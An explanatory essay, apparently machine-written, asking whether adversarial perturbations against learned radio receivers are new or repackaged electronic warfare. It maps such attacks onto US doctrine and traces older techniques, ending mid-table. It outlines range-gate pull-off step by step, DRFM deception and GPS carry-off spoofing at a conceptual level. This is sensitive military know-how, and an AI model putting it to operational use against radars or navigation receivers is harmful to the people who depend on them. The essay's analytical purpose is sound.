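# Are adversarial machine-learning attacks on radios new, or repackaged electronic warfare?

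## What are electronic warfare, learned receivers and adversarial perturbations?

Electronic warfare (EW), now called "electromagnetic warfare" in US doctrine, is the military use of electromagnetic energy to attack, protect or exploit systems that depend on the radio spectrum. Since the Second World War, armed forces have jammed enemy receivers with noise, fed them false signals and hidden their own transmissions from them. Since 2018, researchers have described adversarial perturbations, which are small signals computed to make a neural network inside a radio receiver produce a wrong output. These may or may not belong with the established practices of EW.

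The new attacks threaten learned receivers, in which a model trained on data makes at least one decision. In a classical receiver, every decision follows rules that engineers derived from a model of the signal. Specialists disagree about whether the attacks exploit something that classical receivers never had, and their disagreement is about how a radio represents and uses a signal.

### Signals as pairs of numbers

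A transmitter sends information by modulating a carrier, a sine wave at a chosen frequency. Modulation means changing the carrier's amplitude, phase or frequency to match the data. A digital receiver measures the incoming wave at regular intervals and stores each measurement as two numbers. The in-phase component (I) is the strength of the wave's cosine part, and the quadrature component (Q) is the strength of its sine part. PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook on software-defined radio, shows that the pair determines both amplitude and phase. The amplitude is √(I² + Q²), and the phase is the angle of the point (I, Q) on a plane. A receiver with a sample rate of 2 MHz records two million pairs every second.

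A digital radio sends data as a sequence of symbols. In binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), the carrier takes one of two phases, so each symbol carries one bit. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four phases, so each symbol carries two bits. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) varies amplitude as well as phase, so 16-QAM has sixteen possible symbols, each carrying four bits. A scheme's possible symbols, plotted on the I/Q plane, form its constellation. Noise scatters the received points around these symbols, and as PySDR's *Digital Modulation* explains, an error occurs when a point crosses the boundary into a neighbouring symbol's region.

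The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of a signal divided by the power of the noise. It is usually given in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of powers. Equal powers give 0 dB, a tenfold ratio 10 dB and a hundredfold ratio 20 dB; a negative figure means that the noise is stronger. Engineers use a logarithm because radio powers span an enormous range. By the figures in PySDR's *Noise and Random Variables*, a mobile phone typically transmits 154 dB more power than a receiver gets from a GPS satellite, which is more than a thousand million million times as much.

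Suppose a transmitter sends the QPSK symbol at (0.71, −0.71), which has a power of 1, and the receiver records (0.70, −0.40). Noise has moved the point by (−0.01, 0.31), and the power of that displacement, the sum of the two squares, is about 0.1. If the noise is that strong on average, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB. The receiver still recovers the right two bits because the point has stayed in the lower-right quarter of the plane. Someone then adds a further signal of (0.06, 0.08), whose power is 0.01, which is 20 dB below the signal and 10 dB below the noise. The point moves to (0.76, −0.32), and the bits don't change. A nudge of this size is harmless to a decision about one symbol, but it could matter to a decision that uses a hundred or more samples at once, if the nudges all push that decision the same way.

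### Recognising an unknown modulation

Modulation classification is a decision of that second kind. An intended receiver often knows the modulation in advance, but an eavesdropper has to work it out from the signal alone. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) describes the eavesdropper's job as detecting a signal, isolating it in time and frequency, and classifying its modulation, all without synchronisation and with very little prior information. The classification can be used directly for signals intelligence or as a step towards extracting the message. In the military scenario in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024), a force monitors radio channels for traffic between enemy units. Classification is one of the first steps after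 it finds some, and an error there makes the decoding go wrong too. Civilian radios also classify modulations, for example to follow a transmitter that changes its modulation as channel conditions change.

There are two broad families of classifier, the older of which rests on signal theory. A likelihood-based classifier computes how probable the recorded samples would be under each candidate modulation, then picks the most probable. *Deep Learning for Multi-Antenna Modulation Recognition of Radio Signals* (2026) divides these methods into average, generalised and hybrid likelihood-ratio tests, according to the prior knowledge they assume. Yu, Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning*, credit them with optimal accuracy in the Bayesian sense and well-understood error bounds, but the calculation is heavy and requires knowledge of parameters such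 as carrier frequency, phase and symbol rate. Feature-based classifiers need less computation. An expert chooses statistics that differ between modulations, such as higher-order cumulants (numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution beyond its mean and variance), and a decision rule sorts signals by them. These classifiers need less prior information but perform badly in severe noise.

The newer family consists of neural networks that take in raw I and Q samples, with no hand-chosen features. The dataset that Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues used has 220,000 examples from 11 modulation types, at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. Each example is a block of 128 I values and 128 Q values. Training adjusts the network's parameters to match the labels on half of those examples as closely as possible, without any description of what distinguishes, say, QPSK from 16-QAM. Yu and colleagues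 report that such networks reach the best accuracy in the field but need heavy computation and large amounts of training data. They regard the networks' opacity as the most serious drawback, since engineers can't trace how a network arrived at a wrong answer.

Many feature-based classifiers have traits of both families. The system that Yu and colleagues propose, for example, computes human-designed statistics from the signal and then trains ensembles of decision trees on them. It is a learned receiver because training sets its decision rule, but people chose much of what it responds to.

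### What makes a perturbation adversarial

Let x be the block of samples a classifier would receive without an attack, and f(x) the class it assigns to them. An adversarial perturbation is a signal δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong. The attacker computes δ from the model or a substitute for it, and keeps its power below some limit. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, stress that δ is not simply white noise, and give the example of a QPSK signal that a classifier takes for 16-QAM once δ is added. The attacker may want a particular wrong answer, any wrong answer, or only lower confidence in the right one.

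During training, an algorithm changes the model's parameters to reduce a measure of error, the loss, while the examples stay fixed. The attacker solves what Flowers and colleagues call the inverse problem, changing the input to raise the same loss while the parameters stay fixed. Models other than neural networks are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces such attacks back to work in 1988 and to demonstrations in 2004 against the linear classifiers in spam filters. The efficient methods that follow the loss function's gradient date from 2013.

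Computing δ requires some knowledge of f. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model and typically trains a substitute, computes the perturbation on that, and relies on it also causing errors in the target. Usage varies, however. Under the NIST taxonomy, a black-box attacker can query the model and read its outputs. Sadeghi and Larsson, whose radio paper is the closest to that of Flowers and colleagues, called an attack black-box even though the attacker had the entire training dataset. A claim of black-box success therefore means little unless we know what the attacker had.

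*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested how much an attacker's knowledge of the model matters. The target was a simple image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent, and one with neither the training data nor the right architecture still cut it to 18 per cent. These attacks altered the pictures digitally, though. Adesina and colleagues point out that a radio attacker usually can't query the target, and has to gather data for a substitute model through a channel that distorts them.

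### Where an attack can start

The attacker's position decides what the perturbation goes through before it reaches the classifier. Flowers and colleagues distinguish three.

With direct access, the attacker adds the perturbation inside the receiver's processing, immediately before the classifier. The perturbation reaches the classifier undistorted and never reaches the message's intended recipient. Researchers can use this setup to measure how badly a classifier can fail, but it assumes the attacker has already broken into the receiver, which is more a matter of computer security than of EW. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues remark, of military networks in general, that an intruder with that much access could do more destructive things than slightly alter the data.

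In a self-protection attack, the transmitter adds a perturbation to its own signal to mislead an eavesdropper. The perturbation and signal are perfectly synchronised, but the friendly receiver gets the perturbation too. Success therefore has two measures, the eavesdropper's errors and the friendly receiver's bit error rate, which is the share of message bits that arrive wrong. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact input to the eavesdropper's classifier because the attacker is the transmitter. That assumption seems too generous, because noise, fading and small timing and frequency errors change the signal before the classifier processes it. For this reason, Flowers and colleagues hold that the smallest perturbation that works in theory isn't guaranteed to work over the air.

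In the remaining position, a separate emitter sends the perturbation, which combines with the transmission only at the receiver. Flowers and colleagues call this "cover" and imagine one well-powered unit shielding several small radios that lack the energy to do it themselves. A hostile emitter can attack a legitimate receiver the same way, which looks much more like jamming. In both cases the emitter can't rely on being synchronised with the transmitter, so its perturbation must work at any delay between the two signals. But it can use a directional antenna to concentrate the perturbation on the target and largely avoid affecting other receivers.

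### A familiar contest or a new weakness

On one view, adversarial attacks on radios are EW with better mathematics. Flowers and colleagues use "jamming signal" and "perturbation signal" interchangeably because the perturbation is an electronic signal deliberately crafted to impair the eavesdropper. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues compare fragile AI to the radio and radar devices of the Second World War. Those devices and their counters succeeded one another quickly, and the advantage went to the side that was faster to notice a defeated device, withdraw it and field a replacement. The same researchers also found that older methods are often cheaper and more effective than adversarial attacks. But their evidence concerns attacks that hide objects, and they left the use of decoys to later work.

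The opposing view is that training creates new weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems, and hold that this nature allows attacks that traditional software doesn't face. A radar engineer could fairly reply that radars, unlike traditional software, are the relevant comparison, and that they were open to deceptive inputs long before anyone trained one. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues offer more specific evidence. They followed perturbed signals through the layers of a modulation classifier and found that the gap between the clean and perturbed signals widened from layer to layer. By the last layer, it was far larger than the gap produced by random noise of equal size. This sensitivity came from training rather than from an engineer's design, and an attacker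 can search for it.

The US defence research agency DARPA's SABER programme tests military AI against attack. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025), who managed the programme, classifies attacks separately by their means and their effect. The programme covers both ordinary EW techniques and AI-derived techniques that make an AI component fail, but not traditional EW with traditional effects. Bastian calls the combinations of AI and EW or cyber means a "novel class" of attack, although in his classification an old means can have a new effect. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, so the claim of novelty rests on laboratory evidence.

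"New" can thus mean several things, and an attack may be new in one respect and old in another. Seven comparisons keep them apart.

| Test | Question | What would count as new |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What does the attacker want to happen? | A purpose that jamming, deception and concealment never served |
| Physical means | What leaves the antenna? | A transmission that existing EW equipment could not produce |
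| Part exploited | Which stage of the receiver fails? | A decision rule that came from training, while the other stages work normally |
| Power | How strong must the signal be? | The same error for much less power than the older techniques need |
| Knowledge | What must the attacker find out first? | Facts about the model or its training data, beyond facts about the waveform |
| Visibility | Can the victim notice? | Errors without the usual signs of interference |
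| Repair | What must the victim change? | A remedy outside the established ones, such as retraining |

Whether a perturbation saves power depends on the attack it is compared with. It may need less power than noise jamming but no less than a well-made deceptive signal. Visibility needs a different definition for radio than for image recognition, where a perturbation is invisible if a person looking at the picture misses it. Nobody looks at a radio waveform in that way, so Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues follow earlier work in calling a perturbation imperceptible when its power is below that of the noise.

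Specialists disagree most about how easily a model can be repaired after an attack. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues consider it often trivial to update a model against a specific attack once someone has detected it, and say that changing the software takes hours and retraining personnel takes weeks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a field in which stronger attacks have a history of breaking published defences. Both can be right, because patching a model against one known signal is much easier than building a model that resists the next one.

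## Where does military doctrine place an adversarial perturbation?

Doctrine is the official guidance on how a military's forces should operate. It classifies EW mostly by what a commander wants to achieve, so it is more relevant to comparing the aims of attacks than to the other six comparisons. The main US text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), which replaced their *Electronic Warfare* (2012) and takes precedence over the individual services' publications. Their *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of joint publications dated March 2025, still includes the 2020 text.

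US doctrine divides EW into three parts. Electromagnetic attack uses energy, or missiles that home on transmitters, to degrade, neutralise or destroy an enemy's combat capability. Electromagnetic protection keeps friendly equipment working despite other people's emissions. Electromagnetic support finds, intercepts, identifies and locates transmitters to meet a commander's immediate needs. Signals intelligence often does the same work with the same equipment, but under a different authority. An eavesdropper's modulation classifier would serve either electromagnetic support or signals intelligence.

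### The joint definitions

Jamming has a wider meaning in doctrine than in ordinary speech. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as any deliberate radiation, reradiation or reflection of energy meant to prevent or reduce an enemy's effective use of the spectrum, and so to weaken the enemy's combat capability. The definition requires neither noise nor a minimum power.

Intrusion is the insertion of energy into transmission paths "with the objective of deceiving operators or of causing confusion". Masking is controlled radiation on friendly frequencies that protects friendly emissions from enemy electromagnetic support and signals intelligence without significantly degrading friendly systems. Probing means sending radiation into an adversary's devices to learn their functions and capabilities. Reconnaissance is a separate activity that involves only detecting and evaluating foreign emissions.

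Wartime reserve modes are characteristics and procedures of equipment that help a force as long as opposing commanders don't know or understand them. An enemy who learned of them in advance could exploit or neutralise them, so forces hold them in reserve for a war or emergency and seldom if ever use them earlier (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2012). The definition covers threat-recognition systems as well as sensors and radios, so a secret classifier could qualify, as a secret waveform does.

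EW reprogramming means deliberately changing EW or target-sensing systems, or the tactics for using them, after a validated change in equipment, tactics or the electromagnetic environment. An enemy may cause that change deliberately, or it may result from accidental interference.

### Three classes of deception

An older scheme divides electromagnetic deception by what the false signal represents. In 2012 the Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguished three classes:

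- **Manipulative deception** removes revealing signs from a force's emissions or adds misleading ones.
- **Simulative deception** represents friendly capabilities, real or invented, in order to mislead.
- **Imitative deception** copies the enemy's own emissions.

ATIS's *electronic deception*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, gives nearly the same division.

The 2012 publication removed all three terms from the Defense Department's dictionary but still explained them in its text. The 2020 glossary has no entry even for electromagnetic deception, although an appendix on EW activities mentions it alongside jamming and intrusion as a way to degrade enemy systems.

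The Department of the Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023) still uses these classes and gives examples. In manipulative deception, a unit that is about to withdraw might transmit false plans and requests for ammunition, as if it were about to attack. In simulative deception, a force that intends to attack might arrange its surveillance radars in a typical defensive pattern. In imitative deception, operators might enter an enemy's radio network, using its call signs and procedures, and give its commanders harmful instructions.

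According to the Department of the Army, manipulative and simulative deception succeed only if a force understands how its own transmitters appear to the enemy. An attacker who trains a substitute for an eavesdropper's classifier is trying to gain the same understanding by calculation.

### Matching attacks to categories

The table lists the nearest doctrinal category for each kind of machine-learning attack, along with two things a defender might do. The matches are interpretations, since machine learning does not appear in any of these definitions.

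| Action | Nearest category | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile emitter perturbs the input to a legitimate receiver | Jamming, or intrusion if the aim is to deceive | Only one decision may fail while the rest of the receiver works |
| A transmitter perturbs its own signal to mislead an eavesdropper | Masking or manipulative deception | It is masking only if the friendly receiver still works well |
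| A friendly emitter covers other radios with a perturbation | Masking, and also jamming of the eavesdropper | One emission belongs to two categories |
| A perturbation makes a friendly signal pass for a different friendly type | Simulative deception | The false type may exist only in the model's output |
| A perturbation makes a friendly signal pass for an enemy type | Imitative deception | The signal need not closely copy the enemy's emissions |
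| An attacker sends test signals and watches for a reaction | Probing | The attacker may never see the model's output |
| An attacker records signals to train a substitute model | Reconnaissance or electromagnetic support | The training itself involves no emission |
| An attacker transmits false signals for an enemy to collect as training data | Electromagnetic deception | The harm comes later, after training |
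| An intruder alters samples in the receiver or files in its training set | Cyberspace attack | The intruder may have entered by radio |
| A defender keeps a model secret until war | Wartime reserve mode | A substitute may reveal enough to attack it |
| A defender retrains a model after an attack | EW reprogramming | Someone must first establish that something has changed |

Masking is the closest match in military doctrine. In a self-protection attack, the transmitter sends a perturbation of controlled power on its own frequency to protect its transmission from an eavesdropper. The friendly receiver's bit error rate shows whether the perturbation has degraded friendly communications too much. The "cover" that Flowers and colleagues proposed, in which one emitter shields several small radios, also meets the definition of masking, because the energy can come from the protected radio or from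 another one nearby.

The same self-protection attack can also be manipulative deception, because modulation is one of the signs forces use to recognise each other's equipment. The Department of the Army includes modulation type in the electromagnetic order of battle, its record of enemy emitters and their characteristics. A perturbation obscures a revealing sign if it only lowers a classifier's confidence, and supplies a misleading one if it makes the classifier give a wrong answer the attacker chose.

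Making a classifier report the wrong class isn't automatically imitative deception, which in doctrine means imitating the enemy. A perturbation that makes a friendly QPSK signal register as 16-QAM is imitative only if 16-QAM would make the transmitter look like the enemy's. If 16-QAM suggests a different friendly radio, "simulative" is the better term. The Department of the Army also requires equipment that can convincingly duplicate enemy emissions. Adversarial attacks differ from this traditional practice because an attacker might get a signal labeled as the enemy's without duplicating much of the enemy's emissions.

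An attacker can probe a radio by transmitting test signals but, as Adesina and colleagues noted, usually can't query the model. The target's reaction may still provide indirect evidence. To assess an electromagnetic attack, the Department of the Army checks whether the targeted radar raises its power or changes frequency. A similar reaction could show the attacker that a test signal had an effect, but it would reveal far less about the model than its outputs would.

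Militaries keep wartime reserve modes secret on the assumption that an enemy unfamiliar with them will be unable to counter them. That assumption is less certain for a machine-learning model. In the RAND image experiment, an attacker with neither the training data nor the right architecture did almost as much damage as one with full knowledge. A secret waveform may be a better reserve than a secret classifier, at least if the classifier's task is common enough for an enemy to build a good substitute.

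### Does a deceived model count?

Intrusion is the hardest category to apply because its glossary definition refers to deceiving "operators", and a neural network isn't an operator in the ordinary sense. If a receiver acts automatically on its own classification, the attack may not deceive a person. Read strictly, the definition covers a perturbation only if the attacker meant to mislead someone who relies on the output or to cause "confusion", which the glossary doesn't define.

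The rest of the doctrine gives that reading little support. The main text of the 2020 publication describes intrusion as deceiving or confusing enemy forces, and an appendix describes deception as giving false inputs to enemy operators and "higher-level processing functions". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2012 definition of electromagnetic deception also covers misleading information sent to weapons that depend on the spectrum, and the Army's 2023 text keeps that wording almost unchanged. The ATIS entry, which uses older terms, also includes "electronics-dependent weapons".

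The 2020 publication lists flare rejection logic for infrared missiles, which helps a missile ignore decoy flares, as an example of electromagnetic protection. A missile has no operator on board, so military planners were already concerned with deceiving and protecting automatic decision-making, whether or not the decision rule was trained on data. Deceiving a model therefore counts as deception, and it would be odd to exclude it from intrusion.

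It is harder to say what counts as conveying misleading information. When a unit transmits a false request for ammunition, an enemy analyst can understand the message perfectly and still be misled, because the content is false. In a self-protection attack, the perturbed QPSK signal still carries its original message, and the intended recipient can still read it if the attack works as planned. The eavesdropper is misled because its model misinterprets a mostly genuine signal. Decoy flares are a closer comparison, as few people would mistake one for an aircraft. The joint description of deception includes the "distortion" of evidence as well as its falsification, which seems broad enough to cover a perturbation, although it then covers two quite different ways of producing a false belief.

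### Why almost any hostile emission fits

These definitions would cover nearly any radio technique that an enemy used on purpose. An emission counts as jamming if somebody deliberately radiated it to reduce an enemy's effective use of the spectrum. Broadband noise, a false radar echo and an adversarial perturbation all fit that description, even though they may work by entirely different means. Their shared classification is good evidence that the attackers want the same things, but very weak evidence that they use the same methods.

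*Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024), a study from the US Army Cyber Institute, describes two attacks on an air-defence sensor. In the first, an attacker floods the sensor with radio energy so that it can no longer detect aircraft. In the second, a crafted signal exploits a flaw in the sensor and delivers commands to its processor, which then reports incorrect data. Either way, the air-defence system fails to identify hostile aircraft. An adversarial perturbation could produce the same failure without overwhelming the sensor or giving it commands, so classifying attacks by their effect can't distinguish the three.

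To describe such differences, Olson and colleagues propose sorting transmissions into four layers: power, waveform, protocol and message. Power attacks rely on the strength of the emission, and waveform attacks manipulate its modulation or other physical characteristics. Protocol attacks exploit the rules devices use to exchange information, and message attacks manipulate the information itself. An adversarial perturbation belongs mainly in the waveform layer. That label is more informative than "jamming", but a false radar echo would probably go in the same layer. The dispute about novelty is largely over what happens after the signal reaches the receiver, which the layers don't describe.

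The same study also compares attacks by how well a commander can predict their effects. Conventional jamming is fairly predictable, because planners can estimate the result from power, distance and frequency. For a perturbation, they would also need to know how the target model responds, and in a black-box attack they can only estimate this from a substitute model. Olson and colleagues associate this uncertainty more with cyberspace operations, where attackers often don't fully understand the target system. A perturbation could therefore meet the definition of jamming and still be much harder to plan than ordinary jamming.

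Olson and colleagues recommend keeping the definitions broad to leave room for future capabilities. Because the definitions are broad, a new radio attack will usually fit an existing category, however novel its mechanism. The category can still determine who pays for a capability, who is responsible for it and who may authorise its use.

### What falls outside electronic warfare

The boundary between electromagnetic attack and cyberspace operations depends largely on how an attack reaches its target. Olson and colleagues hold that an attack delivered without electromagnetic energy can't be electromagnetic attack. They allow two exceptions because doctrine includes them by definition. These are missiles that home on transmitters and chaff, the metallic strips that produce confusing radar echoes. Using a computer network to change samples just before they reach a classifier is therefore not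 electromagnetic attack, even if an antenna could have added the same numbers. Neither is altering a stored training set or stealing a model's parameters for a white-box attack.

Some computer intrusions, however, fall in an overlap between cyberspace operations and electromagnetic attack. In another of the study's examples, a manufacturer has left a fixed password in a small drone's software. An attacker within range logs in over Wi-Fi and orders the drone to shut down. The attack uses a login and a command, but it travels entirely by radio and affects only one nearby target, so Olson and colleagues judge that its risks match those of electromagnetic attack. Entering a learned receiver by radio and then altering its samples would fall in the same overlap.

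Poisoning can also fall on either side of the boundary, depending on whether the attacker edits the training files or transmits false signals for the enemy to record. Even transmitted signals may have effects beyond radio range. The study describes a malicious program that spreads from one enemy radio to the next, entirely over the air, and warns that it could travel beyond the intended area. False training signals might spread their effects less directly, since a transmission recorded in one place could influence every receiver that later used the resulting model, including receivers beyond the original emitter's range.

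## How did jammers exploit the way receivers work before machine learning?

Military doctrine classes noise and false echoes together because both deny an enemy the use of the spectrum. Noise keeps a receiver from detecting the wanted signal, while a false echo can succeed even when the wanted signal is still detectable, because the echo better fits the receiver's rule for choosing which signal to follow. Armed forces were using both methods by 1941.

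### Beams and foil

In 1940 and 1941, German bombers attacked Britain at night by following radio beams. In the Knickebein system, one beam carried dots and the one beside it carried dashes, and a pilot who heard a steady tone knew he was on the line between them. British stations broadcast imitations of part of this pattern, so pilots could no longer rely on the tone. A later system, Y-Gerät, measured a bomber's distance from a ground station by timing a signal that the station sent and the aircraft returned. The British picked up the bomber's reply and retransmitted it from the BBC's unused television transmitter at Alexandra Palace, which spoiled the measurement. They began at low power and raised it over several nights so that the Germans wouldn't notice a sudden change.

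Radar operators faced similar tricks. In July 1943, British bombers raiding Hamburg hid behind clouds of foil chaff. In June 1944, aircraft flying precise circuits dropped chaff off the French coast to imitate the radar echoes of a nonexistent fleet advancing slowly.

*Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, says that early countermeasures relied mostly on noise, that practitioners turned to deception as they became more skilled, and that noise regained ground once receivers got better at rejecting false signals. The British beam deceptions don't fit the first stage very neatly. According to Masters, a noise jammer needs to know little more than where the target is and what frequency it uses, while a deception jammer must match the carrier frequency, pulse width, pulse rate and scanning pattern, and keep up with any changes.

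Deception jamming takes much less power than noise jamming. Masters points out that a noise jammer has to transmit continuously at the peak power of the signal it competes with, while a deception jammer can transmit in pulses, as the radar does. Against a radar that sends a one-microsecond pulse every millisecond, pulsing alone cuts the jammer's average power by a factor of a thousand.

Deception can also go unnoticed, whereas the victim of noise jamming usually knows about it. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) criticizes traditional countermeasures as obvious and presents adversarial attacks as the remedy. The criticism is fair for noise jamming, but Masters had already listed covertness among the advantages of deception.

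### Stealing a range gate

A radar measures range by timing an echo. Each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres of range, because the pulse travels out and back. Once a tracking radar has found a target, it processes only a short window around the expected delay, called the range gate. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) explains that the radar keeps the gate centred by balancing the energy in its early and late halves. If the late half contains more, the gate moves outward.

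This works well as long as the strongest energy near the gate comes from the target. Range-gate pull-off supplies stronger energy from a jammer, usually one aboard the target aircraft:

1. The jammer receives the radar's pulse and immediately sends back a copy, which arrives together with the aircraft's own echo.
2. Because the copy is stronger than the echo, the radar's automatic gain control turns down the receiver's sensitivity, and the gate settles on the copy.
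3. The jammer delays each new copy slightly more than the last. The gate keeps balancing its two halves around the copy and so drifts away from the aircraft.
4. Once the gate is far enough away, the jammer stops transmitting. The gate is now empty, and the radar has to search for the aircraft again.

In the simplest version, the false range at time t is r + v(t − t₀), where r is the true range, v is the pull-off speed and t₀ is the starting time. At a pull-off speed of 150 metres per second, the false target is 1.5 km beyond the aircraft after ten seconds, and the jammer has added ten microseconds of delay. Some jammers then keep transmitting to maintain the deception. Others stop and repeat the sequence, which may force the radar's crew to track by hand. Masters notes that manual tracking is usually less accurate.

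The real echo keeps arriving throughout, as strong relative to the receiver's own noise as before. A detector that examined the whole range of delays could still find it. The radar loses the aircraft because its tracking rule has moved the gate away from the echo.

The jammer can only move the false target away from the real one at a limited speed. *AWSPNet* (2025), a paper on recognising radar targets and suppressing jamming, notes that the false target must stay within the radar's tracking range as it moves away. At the start, the false target and the real echo are nearly identical, and the radar generally can't tell them apart.

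The required power also depends on the jammer's goal. The copy has to be stronger than the real echo to capture a gate. Calatrava and colleagues say that a copy meant to create an additional false target on a search radar only has to exceed the detection threshold, so it can be weaker than the real echo.

The same method works against speed tracking. A radar that measures the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency caused by motion, may track it with a velocity gate. The jammer matches the echo's frequency, then gradually shifts the frequency of its copy away. Pulling a range gate inward is harder because the copy must arrive before the echo. The jammer has to predict the next pulse, which is impractical if the radar varies the interval between pulses.

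### Why a good copy needs less power than noise

Early repeaters could be fairly crude. But in the 1970s, radar designers developed coherent processing, which uses an echo's exact phase as well as its strength. Existing repeaters couldn't exploit the resulting gain, and according to Calatrava and colleagues, this limitation led to digital radio frequency memory (DRFM). A DRFM samples the incoming pulse, stores it, and reconstructs it with any delay, Doppler shift or amplitude the operator wants.

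The gain comes from a matched filter, which compares the received signal with the waveform the radar transmitted. *Interception of LPI Radar Signals* (Lee, 1991), a Canadian defence study of radars designed to avoid interception, describes it as the optimum filter for detecting a signal in white noise. The gain depends on the time-bandwidth product, which is the duration of the pulse multiplied by the range of frequencies it covers.

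For example, a pulse that lasts 100 microseconds and sweeps across 10 MHz has a time-bandwidth product of 1,000, so it amounts to roughly 1,000 independent samples. When the filter multiplies an echo by the stored waveform, all 1,000 contributions add in step, giving 1,000 times the amplitude of one sample and a million times the power. The contributions of random noise partly cancel one another, so their combined power is only 1,000 times that of one sample. The echo therefore gains a factor of 1,000, or 30 dB, over the noise.

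An echo that reaches the antenna 15 dB below the noise would leave this filter 15 dB above it, and so would a perfect DRFM copy of the same strength. USAFA ECE's *Active Deception*, a reading for a US Air Force Academy course, points out that the copy gets the radar's own processing gain. Random interference doesn't get this gain, so noise within the radar's band would have to arrive 30 dB stronger than the echo, with a thousand times the power of the copy, to reach the same level at the filter's output. Noise spread over a wider band would need still more power.

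The copy and the noise have different effects even at the same output level, since the copy produces a believable false target and the noise makes a real one hard to detect. The 30 dB figure also assumes a perfect copy. Still, a jammer can achieve a lot with little power if its signal suits the receiver's processing.

The operator of a DRFM can use a recorded waveform without understanding it. Masters makes this point about earlier repeaters, which preserved a signal's characteristics by sending the same signal back. The recording replaces much of the knowledge that deception jamming would otherwise require.

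A radar can make old recordings useless by changing its waveform from pulse to pulse. According to EMSOpedia's *Digital Radio Frequency Memory DRFM for ECM applications*, a jammer that must receive each whole pulse before replying can't create a false target less than one pulse width behind itself. For the 100-microsecond pulse, the false target would be at least 15 km behind the jammer, much too far to capture the gate around the aircraft. A "slice repeater" records only a small part of the pulse and starts replying before the rest arrives, but its copy correlates less well with the original and loses some of the gain.

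DRFM also makes noise and deception less distinct, because the jammer can design noise around the victim's receiver. EMSOpedia describes jammers that build noise from a stored pulse, so that the interference closely fits the radar's bandwidth.

### Capturing a navigation receiver

Satellite-navigation receivers also depend on correlation. Each satellite transmits a known code, and the receiver shifts its own copy of the code in time until the two line up. The receiver uses the shift to calculate its distance to the satellite, and uses distances to at least four satellites to calculate its position and the time. A tracking loop then keeps the codes aligned, typically by comparing slightly early and late versions of the copy, much as a radar balances the two halves of a range gate. The ordinary civilian codes are public, so a spoofer can generate them too.

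*GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026), a study of satellite navigation in connected vehicles, examines an attack called carry-off. The spoofer synchronises its false signals with the genuine ones, then gradually raises their power until the receiver tracks them instead. The spoofer can then change the position the receiver calculates by changing the timing of the false codes. In the study's test design, a vehicle drives past a roadside software-defined radio and receives real and false signals together, so experimenters can measure the error in its position. The study cites a standard catalogue of attack patterns that rates carry-off as highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and equipment it requires, but potentially very damaging.

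In a June 2012 demonstration at White Sands, New Mexico, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the GPS receiver of a small hovering helicopter drone. The false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so the autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to take over. The autopilot was working correctly, and so in a sense was the receiver, which had stayed locked to the strongest signals with the right codes.

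A cruder attack does without careful timing. *A real/fast-time simulator for impact assessment of spoofing & jamming attacks* (2024) describes a flight in a modified light aircraft that carried a simulator, so nobody had to broadcast false signals. For about three minutes, the simulator imitated a transmitter on a nearby roof that rebroadcast genuine satellite signals about 45 dB above their normal strength, or more than 30,000 times the power. The experimenters recorded how the measured distances to the satellites drifted. Two minutes later, the simulator imitated interference strong enough to saturate the receiver. A receiver that monitored signal strength should easily detect a 45 dB jump, but a carry-off attack that starts weak and well aligned would be much harder to detect.

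### The jammer as an optimiser

Engineers found most of the methods described so far by looking for weaknesses in particular receivers. Jamming can also be a mathematical problem of finding the signal that causes the most errors when the jammer's average power is fixed.

*Optimal Jamming against Digital Modulation* (Amuru and Buehrer, 2015) begins with a simple case. A BPSK transmitter sends +1 or −1, and the receiver decides which by the sign of what arrives. Suppose there is no background noise and the jammer has the same power as the signal. If the jammer transmits Gaussian noise, whose values follow the bell curve, the receiver gets 15.9 per cent of symbols wrong. If the jammer instead transmits +1 or −1 at random, the two signals agree half the time and the receiver decides correctly. The other half of the time they cancel, and the receiver has to guess. The error rate is then 25 per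 cent, more than one and a half times the rate for Gaussian noise of the same power.

Gaussian noise is inefficient here because most of its values are too small to change the sign of the total, and some are far larger than necessary. A slightly stronger jammer makes the weakness clearer. If it sends +1.2 or −1.2 at random, four things can happen:

| Symbol sent | Jammer adds | Received value | Decision by sign | Decision if the receiver knows about the jammer |
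|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1 (wrong) | +1 |
| −1 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1 (wrong) | −1 |
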